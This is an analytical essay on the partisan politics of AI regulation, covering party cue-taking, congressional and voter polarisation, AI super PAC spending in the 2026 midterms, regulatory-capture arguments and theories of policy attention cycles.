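The cue is clear only when a party's leaders agree. Joe Allen, a critic of AI who works on Steve Bannon's podcast, made this point to Woolf in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, saying that people look to politicians for "social proof". President Trump was signaling that technology companies would lead America into a golden age. Other Republicans, such as Senator Marsha Blackburn and Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, were signaling that those companies were dangerous, so a Republican who trusted all three had no party line to follow.

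### The climate precedent

American opinion on climate change is the best-known case of voters dividing this way. In the late 1990s, Republican and Democratic voters gave pollsters similar answers about whether global warming had begun. In 2001 President George W. Bush, a Republican, rejected the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to limit emissions, and Al Gore, the Democrat he had defeated, later became the most famous campaigner for action. By about 2010 the two parties' voters were far apart. The forum post, which cites a 2013 study of this split by the political scientist Deborah Lynn Guber, stresses that about half the public became more sceptical while the evidence and expert opinion were converging.

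The post appeared after Microsoft's Bing chatbot alarmed users in early 2023. It argued that AI might still avoid the same fate, because most people's beliefs about its dangers were weak and did not yet follow tribal lines.

The comparison with climate is imperfect. Climate scientists agreed on the main point, so a voter who distrusted both parties could follow the scientists. AI experts put the chance of existential catastrophe anywhere from under 1% to 99%, so that voter has no obvious group to follow. But people can experience AI directly in a way they can't experience the planet's average temperature. Two-thirds of Americans said in one 2026 survey that they had used AI at least a few times in the past month. People with direct experience should depend less on leaders' opinions, at least about present harms. Leaders' opinions could still matter a great deal on the risk of extinction,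 which nobody has experienced.

AI also raises several separate issues. A Republican can want limits on children's chatbots, oppose a nearby data centre and still want American companies to stay ahead of Chinese ones. This makes it harder for a party to unite its voters behind a single position on AI.

### Congress divides

In 2023 Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, told Seth Magaziner, a new Democratic member from Rhode Island, that AI was the most important issue Congress would face. The following year, the leaders of both parties in the House appointed the 24-member task force, which produced a 253-page report. All 24 members supported the recommendations, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who served on the task force, remembers it as "a really fun experience".

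In 2026, Magaziner told Anusha Mathur of NOTUS, a Washington news site, that much of this cooperation had stopped. To check that impression, Mathur built a database of members' public statements and bills. Mathur usually classed members as "critical" if they had sponsored safeguards or spoken sceptically about AI, "positive" if they wanted deregulation to speed AI up, and "mixed" otherwise. Mathur found enough material to classify 256 senators and representatives. Nearly 70% of the Republicans were positive and fewer than 15% critical, while nearly 60% of the Democrats were critical and fewer than 15% positive.

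Mathur acknowledges that the method was subjective. The 256 members are fewer than half of Congress, and presumably those with more to say about AI. (The article's party totals, 134 Democrats, 118 Republicans and three independents, add up to 255.) The categories also mix opinions of the technology with opinions of regulation. A member who uses AI every day and thinks it will cure cancer could count as critical for sponsoring a bill on testing.

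Mathur emailed every member to ask whether their label was right. Ten gave interviews and 38 more sent statements. Anxious communications staff for several Democrats said that "critical" was too simple, and about a dozen Democrats left that category as a result. They made up 9% of the Democrats in the database, so the first version must have labelled nearly 70% of Democrats critical, about the same as the share of Republicans labelled positive. Dave Min, a California Democrat, had warned at a public event that AI could lead to "a revolution on our hands". After Mathur's email, he sent a statement that praised AI's exciting innovations and listed its problems, and his label changed to "mixed". The only Republican request for a change came from an aide who wanted their boss moved from "mixed" to "positive".

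The reclassified figures reflect how members want to be seen, which may differ from what they tell an audience at home. Both versions show a wide gap between the parties, but not how fast it opened, because nobody sorted Congress the same way in 2024. Party leaders chose the 24 members of the task force to produce a joint report, so comparing them with 256 other politicians would exaggerate any change. The evidence that attitudes shifted comes mainly from members like Magaziner, who was there throughout but is a Democrat with a view about who was to blame.

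Magaziner blames Trump, saying his hands-off approach "really set things back in Congress". Vince Fong, a Republican from California, also considers the president the strongest voice on AI, but welcomes his influence. Their agreement suggests that members of Congress take cues from the president as well as giving their own. Trump has not been consistently hands-off, since he signed an order in 2026 that added some oversight of AI companies. Large bipartisan majorities are still possible on narrower issues. The Take It Down Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent, including AI-made ones, passed the House by 409 to 2.

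### Outside Washington

Local politicians were moving closer together on AI regulation before the parties' national leaders had settled into these positions. Hatz and colleagues surveyed elected officials from counties, cities and townships, 524 in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. The share of Republicans who thought government should regulate AI rose from 43% to 68%, and the share of Democrats rose from 75% to 84%, which halved the gap between the parties from 32 percentage points to 16.

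Officials in both parties also expected similar effects from AI, such as more surveillance and misinformation. They disagreed more about remedies, with Democrats more supportive of almost every policy in the survey. About half of the officials (52%) said they did not feel informed enough to make decisions about AI, which gives them good reason to look to their party for guidance. The survey ended in 2023, so it can't show whether Republican officials changed their minds again after Trump returned to office.

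Other countries offer a better test of whether the divide comes from ideology or from holding power. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, collected more than 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments, including the US Congress, between January 2023 and April 2026. They searched for words related to AI, then used a language model to pick out the 5,317 speeches that connected AI with work. The model also recorded whether each one presented AI as a threat to workers, an opportunity, or both, and what the speaker wanted to do about it. A researcher who coded 538 speeches by hand agreed with the model's choice of relevant speeches in 97.8% of cases.

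Among speeches that took a clear view of AI, roughly nine in ten from the radical left presented it as a threat to work, while more than 80% of those from conservatives, liberals, Christian democrats and the radical right presented it as an opportunity. Social democrats were split about evenly. The radical right's support for AI is surprising because earlier research found that workers whose jobs are exposed to automation are more likely to vote for such parties, so their politicians had a reason to campaign against it.

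Parties in government were also more likely to call AI an opportunity and to want investment in it, while parties in opposition were more likely to call it a threat and to want it regulated. This held when Chueri and Törnberg compared parties of the same family and allowed for country and year. They describe the pattern but don't claim that winning an election changes a party's position. The speeches are only about work, so they may be a poor guide to how parties discuss catastrophic risk.

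This still helps us understand the United States, where Republicans have held the White House since January 2025. For each party, ideology and power now push in the same direction, because the Republicans are on the right and in government while the Democrats are on the left and out of it. If a Democrat became president, Democrats might become more favorable to AI and some Republicans more worried about its dangers.

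### Have voters followed?

Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) found that in June 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. (Pew counts independents with the party they lean toward.) Republicans had been more worried than Democrats in 2023, but their concern had since fallen while Democrats' concern had risen.

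Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports a similar change in trust. The later trust figures come from a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults, part of the Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026).

| Share who were | Dates | Republicans | Democrats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 2023, then June 2025 | 59%, then 50% | 46%, then 51% |
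| Not confident that companies will develop and use AI responsibly | 2024, then February 2026 | 60%, then 53% | 59%, then 65% |
| Not confident that the government will regulate AI effectively | 2024, then February 2026 | 70%, then 61% | 54%, then 74% |

On all three questions, Republicans became less worried and Democrats became more worried, as one would expect if voters were following their leaders. But a Democrat was president at the earlier dates and Trump at the later ones. People tend to trust a government more when their own party runs it, so much of the change in the last row is probably about the president rather than AI. In a separate Pew survey in March 2025, 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, and 36% trusted the United States. Among Republicans, 54% trusted the United States and about a third trusted the EU.

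The change in attitudes to companies is harder to explain that way, since a company's managers don't change after an election. The Washington Times (2026) reported a similar shift in the Axios Harris Poll 100, which ranks the reputations of well-known firms. OpenAI's score was one point higher among Republicans than Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The gaps for Nvidia, Meta and X also grew in the same direction. In the same poll, 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had improved over the past year, so the newspaper's claim that Democrats have "almost no favorable view" of AI companies goes too far.

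Anthropic is an exception, with Republicans and Democrats rating it within one point of each other. Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using its products after it refused to let the government use them for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. If Republicans simply copied the president, they should have rated the company much lower than Democrats did. Perhaps his attack cancelled out the higher rating Republicans would otherwise have given Anthropic, as they did the other AI firms. The poll first included Anthropic in 2026, so there is no earlier score to check.

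When Pew asked again in June 2026, 52% of U.S. adults were more concerned than excited about AI. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) breaks this figure down by age but not by party. Other polls suggest that the parties have moved apart since 2025. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious in September 2026, compared with 29% of Republicans. The polls used different questions, so they don't prove that the gap opened in a year.

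### Where Republican voters haven't followed

Many Republican voters disagree with most of their representatives on AI regulation. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026), based on a survey of 1,330 citizens in February and March, found that 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported a late September poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago. In that poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. The parties were more than 20 points apart in both polls, but a majority of each party held the same view.

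Republican voters may not know Trump's position on AI. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters in mid-September, found that 77% of Republicans approved of Trump's job performance, but only 40% approved of his AI policy, and 42% were unsure. Asked whether to put safety or innovation first, 73% of Republicans chose safety, compared with 80% of Democrats. The results sheet doesn't name the polling company, so these figures deserve less weight than the others. If they are roughly right, though, many Republicans have not yet had a clear cue from Trump and could still move toward his position once they do.

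The Annenberg survey also asked whether Kamala Harris, whom Trump beat in 2024, would have done better than Trump in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would have. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight; the gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were 75 or 76 points. But a question that names two presidential candidates mostly measures which one people prefer, so it makes AI look more partisan than it is. The share of people who expected no difference between Trump and Harris may better show how unsettled opinion on AI still is. It was 22% in each party on AI, compared with 6% or 7% on immigration.

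Voters in both parties often share a worry about AI but disagree about what to give up to address it. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were divided over whether to slow down at the risk of falling behind other countries. Trump's voters were especially keen to stay ahead. Republican politicians also argue for staying ahead of China, and this may be the issue on which their cues have influenced voters most.

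Concern about AI's effects on the environment grew over the year, and PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) presented this concern as common ground. Yet Labow reports that Democrats and Republicans differed much more over whether the government should prioritize limiting environmental harm than over whether it should prioritize keeping AI under human control or protecting workers. Likewise, Hatz and colleagues found that local officials agreed more about AI's effects than about policy.

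Voters may therefore be starting to follow their leaders in how much they worry about AI and whom they trust with it, but most Republicans have not accepted the case for light regulation. Polls can't show whether voters are following politicians or politicians are responding to voters. In the Annenberg survey, half of employed Democrats said they were worried about losing their job or hours to AI, compared with 32% of employed Republicans, and Democratic politicians may be responding to that worry. An experiment could separate the two explanations by telling a random half of participants where their party's leaders stand on a proposal before asking everyone's opinion of it.

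### Splits inside both parties

The gap between Republican politicians and voters gives the party's populists an opening. In 2025, Woolf described them as opponents of a technology wing that included Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen and Senator Ted Cruz. Their objections vary. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, wanted light regulation but feared that Congress would block her state's new law protecting children from AI. Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders and 16 other Republican governors praised Trump's vision of American dominance in AI but also opposed the plan to block state AI laws, which the Senate dropped in July 2025. Some evangelicals believe that God gave people a special place that no machine should take. Joe Allen calls the attempt to build something greater than the human mind one of the "most blasphemous endeavors" anyone could undertake.

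Tech Brew (2025) reported that by November 2025 Senate Republicans had begun to investigate large AI companies over child safety. The split continued into 2026. Senator Josh Hawley kept attacking the industry, and no Republican who spoke to Mathur wanted to abolish regulation altogether. Rothschild (2026) reported in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* that in September Trump raged online against "doomers" while other Republicans took more nuanced positions. Still, fewer than 15% of the Republicans in Mathur's database counted as critical. The populists get a lot of attention for such a small group, perhaps because Republicans who attack big companies are more newsworthy than those who praise them.

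Many Democratic voters are worried about AI, and the party has obvious reasons to oppose the industry. Brian Chen, of the research institute Data & Society, lists the threat to organised labour, the environmental damage from data centres, and the technology industry's visible support for Trump, including at his inauguration. Chellie Pingree of Maine told Mathur that people who lose their jobs to AI won't accept "pro-business" as an answer from their representative.

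Yet many of Pingree's colleagues dislike the anti-AI label, as the calls from their staff showed. Some share the Republicans' fear of losing to China. Most of those Mathur interviewed said they wanted to protect consumers rather than hold companies back. The industry's campaign spending is another reason for caution. Even Bernie Sanders, an independent who wants a moratorium on new data centres, has said that AI isn't inherently bad and that what matters is who controls it and for what purpose. Rothschild describes the Democrats as "all over the map" and says they agree that AI is urgent but have no common plan.

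Voters don't seem to know which party to trust on AI either. Rothschild reports a New York Times/Siena poll from September 2026 in which Republicans led on the issue by 42% to 40%, within the margin of error. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found a significant Democratic lead. *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), from the progressive polling group Navigator Research, found a small Democratic lead in early October. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% said that neither party could do a good job. When so many people trust neither party, polls may disagree partly because some pollsters push harder for a choice. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) quotes a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which a majority thought that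 neither the administration nor Congress was taking the risks seriously enough.

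## Who pays for the argument, and does the money change it?

Some Democrats avoid the anti-AI label partly because they fear the industry's campaign money. Sataua (2026), in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*, reports that AI-focused super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, while a few years earlier the industry barely figured in campaign finance. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. A good part of the $79 million came from groups that want stricter rules for AI, and the total is small next to the more than $11 billion that all sides spent on political advertising.

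### The donors

Leading the Future, the largest network, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) traced $125 million of its funding to OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders. The network's Democratic arm is Think Big, and its Republican arm is American Mission.

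The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and also has an arm for each party. Anthropic has given $40 million to the non-profit behind it, Public First Action, which does not have to name its donors. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, notes that Anthropic barred the non-profit from using its money on elections. That condition may make little difference, because Anthropic's gift can pay for the non-profit's other work and free other donors' money for campaigns. Koltai found that the non-profit had passed $24.3 million to its super PACs.

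Companies also pay lobbyists. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before, and Anthropic reported $720,000, up from $280,000. Meta reported more than $24 million, though its lobbying covered many subjects besides AI. These filings list the bills lobbyists discussed but not what the lobbyists asked for.

The safety camp's money comes largely from philanthropy. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, supplied the $336 million for safety research that Müller and Spielkamp complained about. It also gave $55 million in 2019 to start a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, and it has paid for fellowships that place AI specialists in congressional offices. The Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 pause letter, received cryptocurrency worth about $665 million from the programmer Vitalik Buterin in 2021. These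 sums are larger than what either network spent on the midterms, but they cover many years and much of the money went to technical research.

### What the midterm money achieved

The biggest fight was over a Democratic congressional primary in New York in June. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had co-written the RAISE Act, a New York law that makes large AI developers publish safety plans. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future beat its target without getting a friendlier member of Congress.

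Spending on this one primary also skews the national totals. White (2026), in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, calculated that AI groups spent $50.2 million to help Democrats and $28.8 million to help Republicans. Without the roughly $23 million that the two networks spent for and against Bores, the totals for the two parties would have been about equal.

The table shows the Bores primary and the main competitive general elections in which the two camps spent money. The figures come from Sataua and from White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026). Some of the money was spent in the candidates' earlier primaries, and a few of the sums come from allied groups outside the two networks.

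| Race | For light regulation | For stronger safeguards | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York 12th, Democratic primary | $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | | Graham lost |
| Montana 1st | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | | Flint lost |
| North Carolina 1st | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) | $612,000 against Buckhout | Buckhout lost |
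| Florida 25th | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
| Alabama 2nd | | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) | Marques lost |
| Colorado 8th | | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R), $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (D) | Rutinel won |
| Nebraska, Senate | | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won |

Six of the seven Republicans in these general elections lost, regardless of which camp had supported or opposed them. The simplest explanation is that it was a very good year for Democrats, so the results are poor evidence that voters punished candidates for taking the industry's money or rewarded them for supporting regulation.

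Leading the Future had also largely stayed out of the close races. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the super PAC spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent. Campaign finance observers told Sledge that the groups had noticed how much the public disliked AI. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

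Backing safe candidates can make a group look powerful. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC whose methods the AI groups copied, told an industry newsletter that it had supported the winner in 86 of 93 races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. A legislator who hears only the overall record may think that opposing the group is much more dangerous than it is.

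### Were the advertisements about AI?

Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns and found that ads from both networks, Leading the Future and Public First, often left AI out and varied their political message to suit the audience. Leading the Future paid for Think Big's praise of a Democrat in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA", Trump's political movement, and for American Mission's description of Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, as a "MAGA warrior". Public First's two arms did much the same in Texas, where they supported one Republican and one Democrat.

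Wright reported for CNN on an ad that attacked Bores, who used to work for the data company Palantir, because Palantir's software helps the federal immigration agency ICE. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, was one of the backers of the network that ran the ad.

Cryptocurrency groups had already done this in 2024. Axios' *No crypto talk in the election ads crypto paid for* (2024) found that their ads covered subjects such as border security and the price of insulin. The method makes sense for a donor who cares about one unpopular or obscure issue, because the ad only has to help a friendly candidate win. But a voter who sees the ad learns nothing about AI and may not learn who paid for it. In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center, an ethics group, filed a complaint with the election regulator about American Mission and Think Big. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding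 Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) reports the center's allegation that each group sent more than 90% of its spending to two Delaware companies, and that this concealed the firms that made the ads.

Some paid messages did concern AI policy. Leading the Future has an offshoot, Build American AI, for advertising about issues instead of candidates. Tech Oversight (2026), a group that campaigns against big technology companies, quotes a WIRED investigation that found marketing agencies offering influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting China's progress in AI as a threat. Such payments could affect debate more than candidate ads do, because viewers may mistake the argument for the influencer's own opinion.

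Candidates and parties talked about the industry far more openly. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races in which Democrats or their allies ran ads about technology companies or AI, at an estimated cost of $60 million. It found only two such ads from 2020 to 2024. The group wants Democrats to keep using this message, so it has a reason to count generously. Most of the ads were about the cost of living or corruption, so few voters will have learned much about the risks of AI from them.

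In several races, the donations became a campaign issue. In North Carolina, an ad attacked Buckhout for having an AI super PAC's support. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) describes a South Carolina ad that called Graham "Data Center Darline" and told voters that data centres were "bankrolling her campaign". Graham had said in a debate that the country needed to build data centres, so the ad was partly about policy. But it only gave voters a reason to distrust her, without explaining why building data centres would be wrong.

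### Does fear serve the companies that spread it?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets the government to write rules that benefit the industry. Critics of safety advocacy say AI companies frighten legislators into requiring licences and tests, which a rich company can afford and a new competitor can't. In October 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

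Some evidence supports the charge. In May 2023, when OpenAI was the market leader, Altman asked the Senate for an agency that would license the most capable models. Anthropic funds a campaign in favour of regulation. The philanthropic and commercial sides also overlap. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money, was an early investor in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president.

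But if strict rules protected the leading companies, their executives should all want them, yet Brockman has paid millions to prevent them. Andreessen Horowitz's opposition fits the charge better, since the firm invests in many start-ups. The RAISE Act's main duties also apply to large developers, so it is a poor way to keep small ones out, although a growing company would eventually have to meet the same requirements. And a rule can be good even if it helps established companies. Drugs should be tested before they are sold, for example, even though drug companies benefit from the cost of clinical trials.

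A related charge is that philanthropic funders reward alarm. A researcher who decides that the danger is negligible has less to offer a funder who considers it urgent, and this probably affects the field. The usual reply is that Bostrom and Yudkowsky were worried long before there was much money in it. Open Philanthropy also paid for the eight-week collaboration in which the sceptics stayed sceptical, and a funder that wanted only alarm would not have paid for that. It would be surprising if grants had no influence, but their main effect may be to determine who can afford to argue about extinction full time, without changing what those people believe.

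### Did the companies mean it in 2023?

Critics of the industry draw the opposite conclusion from the same Senate testimony. They say the companies asked for regulation while it was popular and hypothetical, then fought it when it became likely. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before companies release AI models would be "disastrous". By then OpenAI had opposed a California safety bill and asked the White House for relief from state laws. Brockman's donations followed within months.

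The companies' defenders reply that Altman asked for federal rules in 2023, and that opposing fifty different sets of state rules is consistent with that. They also point out that Brockman gave the money personally, and argue that a company is not responsible for everything its president does with his own money. The first reply explains the opposition to state laws but not the change of mind about federal approval, which is close to what Altman had proposed. There may have been good reasons for that change, since by 2025 both the competition with China and the government in Washington looked different. Still, a company could show it meant what it said by supporting a specific, binding bill that has a chance of passing.

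### A theory of why leaders might want a divided public

In *Polarization by Design*, Kunievsky (2025) asks what mix of opinions a leader would want the public to hold if AI made persuasion very cheap.

The basic model has one leader, or ruling group, and two possible policies. In each period, circumstances determine which policy the leader prefers, and the leader can't predict the next period's circumstances. The leader needs at least half the public's support to carry out a policy, and can pay to change people's minds. The cost rises faster than the number of people persuaded, so persuading 20% of the public costs more than twice as much as persuading 10%.

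Suppose that 70% of the public supports compulsory testing of AI models. The leader supports it too, but has an even chance of wanting to abolish it next year. Suppose also that the cost of persuasion is the square of the number of percentage points by which public support moves, and that getting the right policy is worth more than any cost in the table.

| Support for testing after this year's persuasion | Cost this year | Cost next year if the leader changes course | Expected total |
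| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% (leave opinion alone) | 0 | 400 | 200 |
| 63% | 49 | 169 | 133.5 |
| 60% | 100 | 100 | 150 |
| 50% | 400 | 0 | 400 |

Even though the majority agrees with the leader today, the leader does best by reducing support to about 63%, because a narrower majority is cheaper to reverse. Kunievsky proves that under these assumptions the leader either leaves opinion where it is or moves it toward an even split. Over many periods opinion drifts toward 50–50, and it does so faster when persuasion is cheaper.

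The result changes when two leaders with opposite aims alternate in power. An evenly divided public is easy for the next leader to win over, so each leader has a reason to build a majority large enough to be expensive to overturn. Kunievsky calls these positions "semi-lock" regions. Cheaper persuasion can then make the public more divided or more united, depending on which incentive is stronger.

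Nobody has tested this theory on AI policy, and it fits AI politics rather badly. Leading the Future always wants light regulation, so it doesn't need the flexibility that makes a divided public attractive in the model. If it tried to weaken the present majority for regulation, opinion would move toward an even split, but only as a step toward a majority for its own side. Congress also doesn't reliably do what most people want, since majorities in both parties already think the government has done too little about AI. And "polarization" in the model means only how evenly opinion is split, not how much the two sides dislike each other, so the model can't explain hostility or shallow reasoning.

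### What would show that money changed the debate?

The order of events suggests that much of the money followed a debate already under way. Leading the Future started a month after the Senate rejected a plan to block state AI laws, and Trump had already sided with the industry by then. Most Republican voters still wanted more regulation after a year of spending. Democratic campaigns usually test their messages before paying to broadcast them, so their ads against technology companies probably reflect the public mood more than they create it.

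Better evidence would need a comparison. A researcher could show Build American AI's videos in randomly chosen areas, then ask people there and elsewhere about testing AI models, immediately and again some months later. Another could compare legislators who received an AI group's support with similar ones who didn't, and check whether the supported legislators' speeches changed after the money arrived. A link between donations and votes would not be enough to show that the money changed the votes, because donors look for candidates who already agree with them.

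The money's most important effect may be to discourage legislators from introducing AI bills, and this may also be the hardest effect to find. After Bores, a state legislator with a safe seat and hopes of going to Congress might decide not to introduce one, leaving no ad, speech or vote as evidence. Researchers could look for the effect by checking whether ambitious legislators introduced fewer AI bills after June 2026 than colleagues who were about to retire.

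## Why does political attention to AI risk fade and return?

Governments' attention to AI risk rose sharply in 2023 and had fallen by February 2025, six months before the super PAC network Leading the Future started. AI super PACs didn't exist yet, so they can't have caused that fall. Attention returned in June 2026, while the network was spending heavily to keep regulation light. Political scientists have three well-known theories of why attention moves like this, all older than the present debate about AI.

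### Three theories of attention

In *Up and Down with Ecology*, Downs (1972) asked how long Americans would stay interested in pollution. He thought that most domestic problems pass through five stages. In the first, the problem is already serious, but only some experts and interest groups are alarmed. Dramatic events then alert the public, which is frightened but confident that somebody can fix the problem quickly. In the third stage, people learn what a solution would cost and that many of them benefit from whatever causes the problem, as drivers do from the cars that cause smog. In the fourth, interest declines as some people get discouraged, some avoid thinking about the problem because it feels threatening, and others get bored, while a newer problem competes for their attention. In the last stage, the problem attracts only occasional bursts of interest, though still more on average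 than before its discovery. The agencies that the government created during the second stage usually survive.

Downs expected only some problems to go through this cycle. They tend to hurt only a minority, result from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and lack excitement or have lost it. AI clearly benefits powerful people, and its present harms, such as wrongful arrests, fall on a minority, though extinction would hurt everyone. But AI remains exciting because companies keep releasing models that can do startling things. On this theory, alarm about AI should fade once people see what they would have to give up to regulate it, but it should revive more easily than alarm about smog.

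John Kingdon's theory of policy windows is more about politicians than the public. He based it on 247 interviews from 1976 to 1979, according to SuperSummary's guide to his 1984 book, *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. Kingdon described three "streams" that develop separately: the problems people worry about, the proposals specialists work on, and politics, which includes elections and the public mood. A policy window is open only while all three coincide. Maricopa Community Colleges' textbook chapter *Policy Streams and "Windows" of Opportunity* gives the example of mass shootings in the United States. Support for stricter gun laws can jump by as much as 20% after a shooting, but public interest usually fades within a month.

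Nobody can draft and negotiate a good law in a month, so the people who succeed already have a proposal ready. Kingdon describes them as people who "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand" (quoted in Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success*). Even so, Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) note that most policy windows close before anyone can use them. If the theory holds for AI, fear will produce laws only where somebody has a finished proposal and the people in power want it. An election can close the window even if the danger hasn't changed.

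In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*, Jones and Baumgartner followed issues such as nuclear energy, smoking and car safety over many years. They found long periods of small adjustments broken by short bursts of large change. Most of the time, a small community of specialists runs each issue, and outsiders don't interfere because they accept a favorable view of the specialists' work. They call this arrangement a policy monopoly. The monopoly over civilian nuclear power began to collapse when opponents got people to associate nuclear power with danger and environmental damage instead of economic progress. Previously uninterested politicians and agencies then claimed a say, and they could change policy without persuading the original specialists.

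Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, explain why political attention shifts so suddenly. A government can deal with thousands of subjects at once if specialists handle each one, but Congress and the president can attend to only a few at a time. When a subject reaches them, press coverage, hearings and public worry can each increase the others. This happened with crime in the late 1960s, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Crime later went back to the specialists. New institutions created during such a burst often shape policy long after the public has stopped watching. The theory therefore predicts years of neglect for AI, then a burst of activity, then institutions that outlast it, but it doesn't predict when the burst will come.

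### The rise in 2023 and the fall by 2025

For decades AI was a quiet subject of the kind Baumgartner and Jones describe. In *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, Kraus (2025) found that the term "AI" appeared in a 1982 speech by the French president at the G7, a group of large, rich democracies, and then hardly at all there until 2016. Within about a year of ChatGPT's release, the G7 had a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, including tests for biological threats and for models that copy themselves. Britain put £100 million into a team that became its AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, and the United States launched its own institute that November.

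Britain also held the first of a series of international summits. Their names give a rough idea of how the subject changed.

| Summit | Date | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, with the United States and China among them, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI |
| AI Seoul Summit | May 2024 | 16 companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks |
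| AI Action Summit, Paris | February 2025 | Governments and companies announced huge investments; the United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | February 2026 | The official themes were people, planet and progress; safe and trusted AI was one of seven working groups |

President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office. Vice President JD Vance later told delegates at the Paris summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety. Days after that, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose new jobs included guarding American companies against burdensome foreign regulation. In June 2025 the G7 leaders issued a statement on AI and prosperity that did not contain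 the word "safety".

New names and missing words are weak evidence, because an office can change its name and keep doing the same work. Kraus mentions this possibility for Britain, though dropping bias as a topic was a real change. Governments also took more concrete steps. The European Commission withdrew a proposed law on liability for harm from AI, and Britain kept postponing its AI bill. NATO had been working on a standard to certify that AI projects respected international law. In 2025 it published a plan to adopt new technologies within 24 months, and accepted some extra risk to move faster.

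Some work on risk continued. Britain and China held their first dialogue on AI, several of the institutes kept testing models together, and American states continued to pass laws. Kraus considers these exceptions to the general trend.

### Who lost interest?

Trump's election is the obvious explanation, and it fits Kingdon's theory well. The danger had not changed and the proposals still existed, but the people now in power did not want them. The Trump administration also associated AI safety with the left. Biden-era AI guidance had covered misinformation and diversity, so Republicans who disliked those parts had a reason to distrust the rest.

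Kraus shows that this explanation is incomplete, because France reversed its position a year before the election. France had proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT. About 18 months later, in late 2023, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for them. In between, the French start-up Mistral had raised €105 million to build such models. Mistral co-founder Cédric O, a former minister and a founding member of President Macron's party, warned that the costs of complying with the Act could kill the company.

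This looks like the third stage in Downs's cycle, when people discover who would pay for a solution. But in Downs's account the public loses interest after discovering the cost, whereas here the French government discovered the cost to an industry it wanted to have. It was already retreating around the time of the Bletchley summit, when other governments were at their most enthusiastic.

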